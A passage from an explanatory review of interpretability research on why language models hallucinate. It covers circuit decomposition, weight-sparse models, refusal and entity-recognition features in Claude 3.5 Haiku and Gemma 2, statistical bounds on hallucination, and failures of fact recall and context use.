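- At " princess", the first MLP layer writes information associated with women. Attention in the last layer carries it to " lost", as part of ordinary previous-token behaviour. Removing the piece that writes it there changes the top prediction to " his".
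- At " lost", pieces in the third MLP layer respond to the verb and raise the logits of pronouns.

A search that removed all but the important pieces kept six, almost exactly the main pieces on these two routes. With only these six active, the model gave " her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when the adversary could switch other pieces partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the 150-piece graph, it fell only to 0.443. The six pieces can produce the answer, but they don't explain how the model prevents its other pieces from producing a different one.

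When the model ran the princess prompt with only the corresponding six pieces for "The prince lost", it predicted " his". The pieces that carry gender for the prince respond to both male and female contexts, so the model may default to " his" unless something indicates a woman.

The bracket example shows more clearly what a small circuit can miss. After `<u,v`, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547. Attention in the second and third layers carries information about the opening bracket to "v". The third layer's query depends partly on what the second layer has already brought there, which is query composition. Removing the second layer's attention output at "v" from the original model lowered the probability to 0.015. Removing it from a graph of 158 pieces, with all other unimportant pieces switched off, left the probability at almost 1, which would have suggested that the second layer's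 attention was unnecessary. Under adversarial masks, the probability after the same removal fell to 0.021.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the literature on finding circuits by masking. Their examples show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in other models. A circuit that only has to reproduce one answer can also reasonably be small, because an analyst may not need to know how the model suppresses every alternative. But when an analyst is tracing a false answer, the cause may be that the model failed to suppress it.

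### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece has the role its label describes, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They looked for pieces that were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on the same character elsewhere. They found six in the third MLP layer and edited one to make the model complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

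The edit leaves the piece's input vector $v$ unchanged and replaces its output vector $u$ with $-\alpha\, u_{\text{o}} / \lVert u_{\text{o}} \rVert$, where $u_{\text{o}}$ is the unembedding vector of "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because $v \cdot x$ is negative on emoticons, the minus sign makes the piece raise the logit of "o" there.

The edit worked. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a trained low-rank matrix to its weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA matched the edit's success with fewer side effects, both near emoticons and across other text. With only 10 examples, LoRA did better near emoticons but worse elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues say they deliberately chose a task with a few dedicated pieces, so the edit supports their label for this piece but is weak evidence that hand editing is practical. *Exploration fine tuning with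 parameter decomposition*, an exploratory hackathon project on the same model, reports better results after restricting fine-tuning to the one piece whose label mentioned only German.

### Limits of the decomposition

The adversary can still make the decomposition fail. The KL divergence between the masked model's output and the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training can improve this, but they don't know how much robustness to demand, since complete robustness would also count harmless interference.

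Their graphs have limits too. An edge shows how strongly one piece influences another on a particular prompt, not the function that connects them, so the graph alone can't compute an output. The edges also rely on gradients, which, as in attribution patching, underestimate influence through a head that already puts almost all its attention on one position. And the method has no general measure of how simple a piece is, so it uses rank and frequency as proxies.

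The computation required is another obstacle. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the transformer that estimates causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The researchers expect larger models to need larger estimators.

### Training models with few connections

Another option is to train a model whose weights are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many entries.

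They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below 0.15 when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. They counted every nonzero weight in the circuit as a connection. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models with the same loss on the training data. Removing only the circuit badly hurt performance on its task.

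The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

The researchers used a circuit for closing lists to predict errors. The model must choose between `]` and `]]`, depending on whether the list is nested. An attention head marks each opening bracket and averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If each mark counts as 1, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1. But two brackets among 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a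 flat one. The full model made this mistake on long lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error, making the model close a flat list as if it were nested. The circuit also helped to find a weakness in dense models of similar ability, which failed on long lists too.

Not every circuit is this clear. The components of the string circuit have 41 connections in total, so an analyst could perhaps find the circuit without knowing the task. The main components of the list circuit have 283, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. Some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. The researchers also acknowledge that fixing activations at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar criticism of masking.

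At a fixed total size, increasing a model's sparsity made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. Even so, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, in both training and use. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

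They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond through "bridges", which translate between them before each attention and MLP layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string that began with a double mark with a single one. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer dense model, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary.

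Follow-up work has moved from studying circuits to studying single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in the dense models used for comparison, which included Pythia-70M.

Neither approach has explained a model as large as the ones companies deploy. Llama 3.1 8B, which researchers have studied with attribution patching and neuron circuits, is about 120 times as large as the model that VPD decomposed. Researchers don't know whether VPD's pieces would remain few and readable at that scale, or whether a bridged sparse model could follow a large model's computation closely enough to explain it. The case studies concern grammar, punctuation and short pieces of code. Neither paper uses its method to trace how a model recalls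 a fact or why it gives a false one.

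## Why a model answers when it does not know

Attribution graphs have come closer than weight decomposition to explaining why a model gives a false answer. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the features that determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, declines to answer or guesses when it can't recall a fact.

### Declining by default

The main example is an invented person. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continues with "Pickleball". Pretraining favours such a guess because a sentence that starts this way usually goes on to name a sport. But when a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him.

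In the graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sport promote the names of sports, while "can't answer" features promote the apology. The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant questions a premise or lacks information. Some of their input comes from features that are active in almost any exchange between a user and an assistant, and the rest comes from "unknown name" features. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate the "unknown name" features. Because the first input is present in nearly every chat, Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku declines by default and answers only if something suppresses the refusal.

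The graph for Michael Jordan shows what could suppress the "can't answer" features. Features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which respond to questions about people and things the model probably knows about. All of these have negative edges to the "can't answer" features. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "can't answer" features have a threshold of 1 and receive 3 from the chat format. Batkin's name adds 2 through the "unknown name" features, so the total is 5 and the model declines to answer. Jordan's name adds nothing through those features, and the "known answer" features subtract 4. The total is −1, which is below the threshold, so the "can't answer" features stay off.

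The researchers tested this account by changing one group of features at a time. The strengths in the table are multiples of the features' activations in unmodified runs:

| Person | Features changed | Strength | Start of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | Refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10 | "Chess" 39%, "Tennis" 11.5% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20 | "Chess" 88% |
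| Batkin | "Known answer" | +5 | "Chess" 51%, refusal 9% |
| Jordan | None | – | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20 | Refusal 54%, "Basketball" 34% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20 | "Basketball" 99% |

All the results fit the account except the last. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt never produced a refusal, even at strengths that broke the model's output.

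These experiments test only some of the links. Changing the "can't answer" features could increase or reduce refusal. Strengthening the "known answer" features made Haiku guess about Batkin, and suppressing them made it uncertain about Jordan. The "unknown name" features affected the response about Batkin but could not make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan. The graphs are the only evidence for the links from Jordan's name to the "known answer" features, from Batkin's name to the "unknown name" features, and from the chat format to the "can't answer" features. The label "unknown name" is also an inference, because those features are active on surnames in general.

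The claim that refusal is the default therefore depends on a link that nobody tested directly. Haiku's guess of "Pickleball" in plain text supports it, but removing the chat format also changes much else. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes refusal as Claude's default behaviour. The graphs support this for one model and a handful of questions. The interventions, like many others based on attribution graphs, also had to be very strong.

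### A familiar name and the wrong paper

The same features may explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who made the graphs.

None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Batson. When the researchers activated them at a strength of 5, Haiku said he had written several papers but still didn't name one. At 15, it invented a work called "The Batson Principle", about business ethics.

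For Karpathy, several of these features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they had negative edges to the refusal features. Suppressing them at a strength of −10 made the refusal features more active, and Haiku declined to name a paper. In the invented numbers above, "known answer" features that subtract only 2.5 would leave an input of 0.5, still below the threshold of 1. So recognising the name could be enough to prevent a refusal even if the model can't recall a paper. Haiku would then produce a plausible guess from the stored fact that Karpathy works on deep learning.

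Anthropic calls this a "misfire" and says it can happen when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite fit Karpathy, because the model evidently had information about his field and may have had some about one of his papers. Lindsey and colleagues print a longer answer that begins with the same wrong title and then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write.

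The experiment explains why Haiku answered, but not why it gave the wrong title, because the "known answer" features would have to suppress the refusal before a correct answer too. To explain the choice of title, an analyst would have to trace how the model recalled both papers and why it ranked the wrong one first. This is also a single case, so it doesn't show what share of hallucinations begin with a suppressed refusal. A first step would be to measure the "known answer" features on many questions about familiar people, including questions the model answers correctly and questions it gets wrong.

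### Entity recognition in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found related evidence in Google's open Gemma 2 models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), they used sparse autoencoders to search for recognition features. They asked the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

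For each autoencoder feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. If $f^{\text{unknown}}$ and $f^{\text{known}}$ are these two frequencies, the feature's score for detecting unknown entities is

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

The score for known entities has the opposite sign. To find general features, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

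The best features were in the middle layers, with scores levelling off around layer 9 in the smaller model. The feature for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown entities were active more often on these titles, and those for known entities less often.

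The autoencoders came from the base model, before fine-tuning for chat, but the features also affected the chat model. The researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. With the "unknown" direction, the smaller chat model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, whereas it had refused only some of them before. The "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although it did make the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The researchers also changed every matrix that writes to the stream:

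$$W \leftarrow (I - d\,d^T)\,W$$

With $d$ of length 1, no component can write along the "unknown" direction any more. Refusals then fell sharply. This drop and the steering results suggest that fine-tuning taught the chat model to use a distinction the base model already made. But the steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual vectors they changed, so the steering experiments, like those on Haiku, pushed the model far from its normal state.

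Ferrando and colleagues also found that recognition affects recall. The heads that extract attributes, such as L18H5 and L20H3, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding $\alpha d$ to the vector at a name changes a head's score for that name by

$$\alpha\, x_{\text{query}}^T\, W_{QK}\, d$$

if we leave out normalisation and the rotation for position. When this number is negative, the head attends less to the name and extracts less from it. The "unknown" direction had this effect even on known names, while the "known" direction increased attention. A random direction of the same length served as a comparison.

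The attribution graphs for Haiku could not have shown this, because they hold attention weights fixed. Something similar may happen in Haiku, where failing to recognise Batkin could both trigger a refusal and reduce what later heads read from his name. Strengthening the "known answer" features nearly eliminated Haiku's refusal about Batkin, but the "known" direction had little effect on refusals in Gemma. This might be because the Haiku result involved a group of features and the Gemma result only a single direction.

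Recognition had less influence on Gemma's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure that it knew an entity, the smaller model was biased towards "Yes" even for unknown entities, and steering changed this only slightly.

### Replications and failures

The refusal results also held in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, though the effects were weaker than in the smallest model. Recognition features are therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model, but these experiments did not test whether other models refuse by default.

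The cues that prevent refusal can also be misleading. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that stronger spurious correlations in the training data made models refuse much less often when asked about unknown individuals. For known individuals, accuracy fell mostly because the models refused too often. This would be expected if refusal depends on superficial signs of familiarity, but refusal rates don't show which features are responsible.

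A small informal experiment used Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer to test whether recognition could be transferred from one name to another in Gemma 2 2B, in English and Arabic. It took the 4,697 transcoder features that were active for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not for Batkin, and added them to the Batkin prompt. Adding them at twice their original strength raised the probability of " basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most likely answer. At five times their original strength, the probability fell to 1.6%. In Arabic, the probability of the word for "ball" rose from 18.7% to 28.0% at the original strength but fell to 5.2% at double strength. Doubling still worked on an Arabic prompt about the Eiffel Tower, so this drop doesn't show a general weakness in Arabic.

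The added features probably include some that represent basketball itself, in which case inserting them would supply the answer directly and show nothing about recognition. The Arabic word for "ball" is also a poor measure, since the names of several sports begin with it. Removing the same features from the Jordan prompt lowered " basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing equally many random features lowered it about as much. Another 106 features were active for three well-known people and for none of the invented ones, yet removing them had less effect than removing random features. The experiment compared only five pairs of prompts in English and three in Arabic, and it used a base model, which does not refuse by default. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes the circuit proposed for Haiku.

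### Why training rewards guessing

A separate line of research concerns why training produces models that guess at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, explains this with a statistical argument that applies to any language model, whatever its internal design.

The argument compares producing statements with judging them. Let $V$ be a set of valid statements and $E$ a set of plausible false ones. A test consists half of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution $p$, and half of random false ones. A language model that gives statement $x$ the probability $\hat{p}(x)$ can act as a judge by accepting $x$ if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$. If this judge is wrong at a rate of $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$, the model itself produces false statements at a rate of

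$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements.

To see why, let $A$ be the set of accepted statements. The judge's mistakes are the false statements in $A$ and the valid ones outside it:

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|} + p(V \setminus A)$$

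Each false statement in $A$ has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model produces false statements from $A$ at a rate of at least $|E \cap A|/|E|$. Outside $A$, the model's total probability is at least $p(V \setminus A) - \delta$. Valid statements outside $A$ have a combined probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, since each has a probability of no more than $1/|E|$. The rest of the probability outside $A$ must belong to false statements, and adding it to the rate for false statements in $A$ gives the bound.

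Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the loss. A pretrained model that can't distinguish valid statements from false ones therefore has to produce false ones, even if its training data contain no errors.

Birthdays are a good example, because no pattern connects a name to a date. For such arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on the singleton rate $\text{sr}$, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, $N$. Facts seen once indicate how many others the model has never seen. With a probability of at least 99%,

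$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays this is 364. With a billion training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two correction terms are each about 0.005, so the model gets at least 19% wrong, minus $\delta$.

This bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. It avoids the bound because its $\delta$ is large. Fine-tuning can likewise move a chat model away from the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

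Kalai and his co-authors blame the remaining hallucinations largely on how developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with any chance of being right therefore beats "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for it. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $q$ of being right then has the expected score

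$$q - (1 - q)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive only if $q > t$. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, this is 0.2 when $t = 0.5$ but −3 when $t = 0.9$, so in the second case the model should decline.

The mathematics shows that ordinary scoring favours guessing, but not how much that incentive contributes to hallucinations in actual models. Measuring that contribution would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

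### How the explanations fit together

The statistical account explains which errors to expect and why training doesn't remove them, while the circuit account describes what happens inside one model on one question. The two fit together well in Batkin's case, where pretraining pushes Haiku toward guessing a sport and fine-tuning adds a way to decline.

They are also compatible in Karpathy's case if recognition depends on the name while the singleton rate depends on the fact. Thousands of documents may mention a researcher, but only one may give the title of a particular paper. The name would then suppress the refusal even though the model had hardly learned the title. Asking a model about common and rare facts about the same people would test this. If the explanation is right, the "known answer" features should be about equally active for both, but errors should be much more common for the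 rare facts.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on what a model does by default. Kalai and his co-authors describe models as always in "test-taking" mode, whereas Haiku appears to refuse by default. Other parts of some companies' training may outweigh the incentive to guess. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which tested whether models recognise particular people and projects, found one group of models that often refused and another that never refused and always produced a confident-looking biography. Not all language models, therefore, refuse by default.

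The two explanations could also imply different remedies. If hallucinations come from mistaken recognition, a model needs a better internal signal of what it knows, but if they come from scoring, it may already have that signal and guess anyway. Ferrando and colleagues found some evidence of such a signal in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B. They looked only at questions the model had answered and found a feature associated with text about unknown or undisclosed information. Before the answer, this feature was more active for a random wrong answer than for a random right one in about 73% of comparisons. The model thus had some information about its coming errors but still answered.

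Adding a stated penalty for wrong answers to the Karpathy question and measuring the "can't answer" features could separate the two explanations. If Haiku has a usable signal that it can't recall a paper, a higher penalty should increase the activity of these features more for Karpathy than for people whose papers it can recall reliably. If it lacks that signal because it recognizes his name, the penalty should affect both cases about equally.

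## Where recall and context use go wrong

When a model answers instead of declining, its computation can still go wrong at several points between the name in the prompt and the final residual vector. Researchers have studied most of these points separately, on different models and prompts, so a single false answer can match more than one of the failures they describe.

### Not retrieved, or retrieved but not selected

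In normal recall, MLP layers add attributes at the subject's tokens, and later layers extract one of them at the last position. In *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked which of these steps failed when Llama-2-7B-chat, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL gave wrong answers to short factual prompts. In one example, "Toulouse is the twin city of" was completed with " Paris" instead of a correct city such as " Atlanta".

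Their method reverses causal tracing. Meng and colleagues had used noise to destroy a right answer, whereas Yu and colleagues used it to weaken a wrong one:

1. Run the model on the prompt, save all activations, and compute $y = \ln(p_{\text{wrong}} / p_{\text{right}})$, which is positive for a wrong answer.
2. Add random noise to the token embeddings, and keep only noise that lowers $y$.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one activation restored from the first run, and record how much $y$ rises.

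Suppose " Paris" has a probability of 0.4 and " Atlanta" 0.05, so $y = \ln 8 \approx 2.08$. With noise, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.1, and $y$ falls to 0.69. If restoring one MLP output raises $y$ to 1.39, that output has an effect of 0.70 in favour of the wrong answer.

The largest effects came from MLP layers in the lower half of the network, at the subject, and from attention and MLP layers in the upper half, at the last position. To classify each error, the researchers subtracted the average early effect $\bar{E}_{\text{early}}$ from the average late effect $\bar{E}_{\text{late}}$:

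$$\Delta = \bar{E}_{\text{late}} - \bar{E}_{\text{early}}$$

They called an error early-site if $\Delta$ was negative and late-site otherwise. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the two groups differed in other ways too:

| Measurement | Early-site errors | Late-site errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 1,945 (31.9%) | 4,152 (68.1%) |
| Association of subject with right answer | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Association of subject with wrong answer | 0.85 | 2.03 |
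| Noise samples that left the wrong answer ahead | 78% | 51% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 4.39 | 4.17 |

Association here is the dot product of two token embeddings. Toulouse, a typical late-site subject, is strongly associated with Paris. Orica, an Australian company, is a typical early-site subject, and the model answered "January" when it should have named a country. The association scores separate the groups less cleanly than these examples suggest, because in both groups the subject's association with the wrong answer was more than twice as strong as with the right one. The main difference is that late-site subjects had stronger associations with both answers.

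The patching experiment finds activations that support a wrong answer, but this doesn't prove that the right one is absent. Yu and colleagues therefore used direct logit attribution to measure what each layer contributed to the right answer. The lower MLP layers contributed about as much in late-site errors as when the model answered correctly, but much less in early-site errors. Upper attention layers contributed less than usual in both kinds of error. Weak extraction alone doesn't identify a late-site failure, because heads can't extract an attribute that earlier layers never supplied.

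A low contribution from the lower MLP layers could mean that the weights don't contain the fact, or that this prompt failed to trigger it. Patching one prompt doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers can do so by asking the question in other ways, because models often get a fact right in one setting and wrong in another, as ul Islam and colleagues found for short and long answers.

The two steps also develop at different times. Yu and colleagues sorted the errors of the finished Pythia-1.4B, then measured the same contributions in 32 snapshots from its training. For facts the finished model recalled, the lower MLP layers came to support the right answer during roughly the first half of training, and the upper attention layers began to support it only after that. For late-site errors, the MLP layers developed almost normally, but the attention layers never came to support the right answer.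 For early-site errors, the MLP layers came to lower the right answer's logit.

These results cover short prompts and older models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* later found that recall in Qwen-based models depends more on attention, so retrieval failures in those models might appear in different components. The classification also gives every error one of two labels, even when $\Delta$ is close to zero or both steps have failed.

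### A common association drowns a rarer one

A model can learn a misleading association from accurate data. Suppose it has to complete "The name of this North Korean singer is". The right answer might be Hyon Song-wol, but the training data contain many more sentences in which a North Korean's name is Kim Jong Un, so the model may give his name instead. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of error, known as knowledge overshadowing, with a framework called PhantomCircuit.

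They measure it with the relative overshadowing rate:

$$\text{RO} = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare prompt})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common prompt})}$$

If a model gives the common answer to 60% of the rare prompts and 80% of the common ones, the rate is 60/80, or 75%. Dividing by the 80% corrects for common facts that the model hasn't learned yet.

Huang and colleagues trained models with the Pythia architecture on random tokens to control how often each fact occurred. Each prompt had four background tokens and one distinguishing token. Prompts with the same background formed a group, in which one distinguishing token led to a rare answer and the other 5, 25 or 100 led to a common answer.

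The rate often approached 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. Larger models reached the peak sooner and recovered faster. Models with more training data also peaked sooner but recovered more slowly.

Surprisingly, models recovered faster when the common answer was more dominant. This is partly because Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so these models had far fewer rare facts to learn. At six tokens per example, a dataset of 2.6 million tokens holds about 72,000 rare facts if there are 5 common examples for each, but only about 4,300 if there are 100.

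Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the share of the training loss that comes from rare facts. With five common examples for each rare one, and equal losses on all of them, the rare example accounts for 17% of the total, so training mostly improves the common answer. If the loss on the common examples falls to a tenth of its original value while the loss on the rare one stays the same, the rare example's share rises to 67%, and training starts to correct the error. In the experiments, the rate began to fall as this share approached its peak. If training stopped before then, the model would keep the error, which is how the researchers account for overshadowing in large pretrained models. They didn't test this explanation on the training of such a model.

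They then used attribution patching with integrated gradients to look for the components that distinguish a rare prompt from a common one. Some heads in the resulting circuits put more than 20% of their attention on the distinguishing token, where an even split over five tokens would give it exactly 20%. These heads appeared as overshadowing declined and disappeared as it increased. In one snapshot, the rare answer overtook the common one at layer 5, where head 5.1 attended to the distinguishing token and passed information to the MLP layer.

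In a fine-tuned Pythia-410M, removing the top 10% of these heads lowered the rare answer's logit by 0.92 relative to the common answer's, and removing half of them lowered it by 1.42. This supports the account, but the search had selected components for their effect on the same logit difference, and the ablation was not compared with removing other heads.

An error can involve both overshadowing and late-site failure, since overshadowing concerns the training data behind the error and late-site failure concerns its location in the network. A dominant association between Toulouse and Paris could produce signs of both. The more specific sign of overshadowing is that the distinguishing word has too little influence. When Huang and colleagues asked OLMo-7B-Instruct for the name of a scientist "who is not famous for theory of relativity", it answered "Albert".

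### Stored knowledge against supplied text

An association stored in the weights can also override an answer supplied in the prompt. *ReDeEP* examined this in Llama-2-7B-chat, using responses that people had checked against an accurate source text. It scored how each response used the source and how much the MLP layers changed the prediction.

The external context score starts with the 10% of source tokens that a head attends to most. If $e$ is the average of their final-layer vectors and $x_n$ the final-layer vector at the position that generates the response, the score is their cosine similarity:

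$$\frac{e \cdot x_n}{\lVert e \rVert\, \lVert x_n \rVert}$$

The parametric knowledge score applies the logit lens before and after an MLP layer and measures how far apart the two predictions are.

In 1,006 of 1,024 heads, the context score was higher for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. Heads with a larger difference tended to score higher on copying (correlation 0.41). In the later MLP layers, the parametric score was higher for hallucinated responses. The researchers conclude that the model more often loses information after its copying heads attend to it than fails to attend to it.

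Both scores are indirect measures. Every head's context score uses the same vector $x_n$, so the results for the 1,006 heads aren't independent evidence. A response that moves away from the source lowers every head's score. An MLP layer can also change the prediction by using something it computed from the source, without adding any stored fact.

*ReDeEP* also includes interventions on truthful responses. Adding noise to the attention scores of copying heads, or amplifying the later MLP layers that correlated with hallucination, raised the loss more than doing the same to other heads or layers. The model therefore depends on these components to follow a source, but the interventions don't show that they caused the hallucinations in the original data.

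In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) separated the use of text from the use of memory more directly. They asked three models (Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3) questions such as where the Space Needle is, and gave them an altered passage with each question. The models answered from the passage when "New York" replaced "Seattle" in it, but from memory when the replacement was a token such as "-".

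The researchers then patched in activations from prompts with unrelated subjects and answers. Patching about 10 heads at the last position reduced the average probability of the passage's answer to below 5%. For answers from memory, they had to patch more than 30 heads for a large effect. MLP layers mattered more for memory in all three models. In Llama-3-8B, though, the last MLP layer also had a large effect on answers from the passage, so MLP activity doesn't prove that a model is using memory.

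Basu and colleagues could also make a model answer from the passage instead of from memory. Strengthening attention to the replaced token, in the layers most important for using the passage, made the model give that token as its answer in 92% of cases. Setting the outputs of the MLP layers most important for memory to their averages did so in 68%. Without intervention, a head that locates answers in the passage attended strongly to the replaced token even when the model answered from memory. This agrees with *ReDeEP*'s conclusion that attending to the source isn't enough.

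But a dash is an implausible alternative to " Seattle". A model that ignores the dash may be treating the passage as damaged, whereas a summary that puts a Lyon office in Paris ignores a good answer. The switch also replaced true answers with punctuation, so it shows that these components can control which source the model uses, but not that they caused a real error.

### Encoded but not used

The right answer can reach the final residual vector without becoming the output. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call an error procedural if the prompt fully determines the answer and the model still gets it wrong. In one of their two tasks, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and then KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and the model must give KEY1's value. In the other, the prompt gives a single key several values in turn, and the model must give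 the first. There are about 50 possible answers, all single tokens.

They divide errors with two differences between logits. If $C$ is the set of possible answers and $v^*$ the right one, then

$$\text{gate gap} = \max_{v \in C} z_v - \max_{x \notin C} z_x, \qquad \text{value gap} = z_{v^*} - \max_{v \in C,\, v \ne v^*} z_v$$

If the gate gap is negative, the model outputs something that isn't a possible answer, such as punctuation. This is a gating error. If the gate gap is positive but the value gap is negative, the model outputs a wrong value, which is a binding error. For example, suppose the logits are 7 for the correct answer "apple", 9 for "banana" and 6 for the best other token. The gate gap is 3 and the value gap is −2, so this is a binding error. If the best other token had a logit of 10, this would be a gating error, even though "banana" would still have a higher logit than "apple".

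With 256 tokens of filler per gap, Qwen2.5-3B answered 10.7% of the first task's questions correctly, and 65% of its errors were binding errors. With 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B answered 38.5% correctly, and 98% of its errors were binding errors. The share of each error type depends heavily on the filler, which repeated the competing value 12 times in these tests. When the filler instead repeated one neutral token 256 times, 79% of Qwen's errors were gating errors.

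Karim and colleagues next trained linear probes to read the right value from the residual stream at the position of the answer. The table shows their accuracy on Qwen's binding errors, where guessing would give about 2%:

| Task | Filler tokens | Embedding | Layer 18 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 1.9% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| First value of one key | 256 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
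| First value of one key | 512 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The unembedding is also a linear readout, so the final vector must hold the right value in directions that don't raise that value's logit enough. The low accuracy at layer 18 suggests that this information reaches the last position late. The probe's accuracy also declined with distance. With 512 tokens of filler in the second task, it failed on seven errors in eight, so the evidence that the value is "encoded but not used" is much weaker there.

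To compare what the vector holds with what the model uses, the researchers apply Fano's inequality. If $M$ values are equally likely and the model chooses the wrong one at a rate of $\varepsilon$, its choice carries at least

$$\ln M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln(M-1)$$

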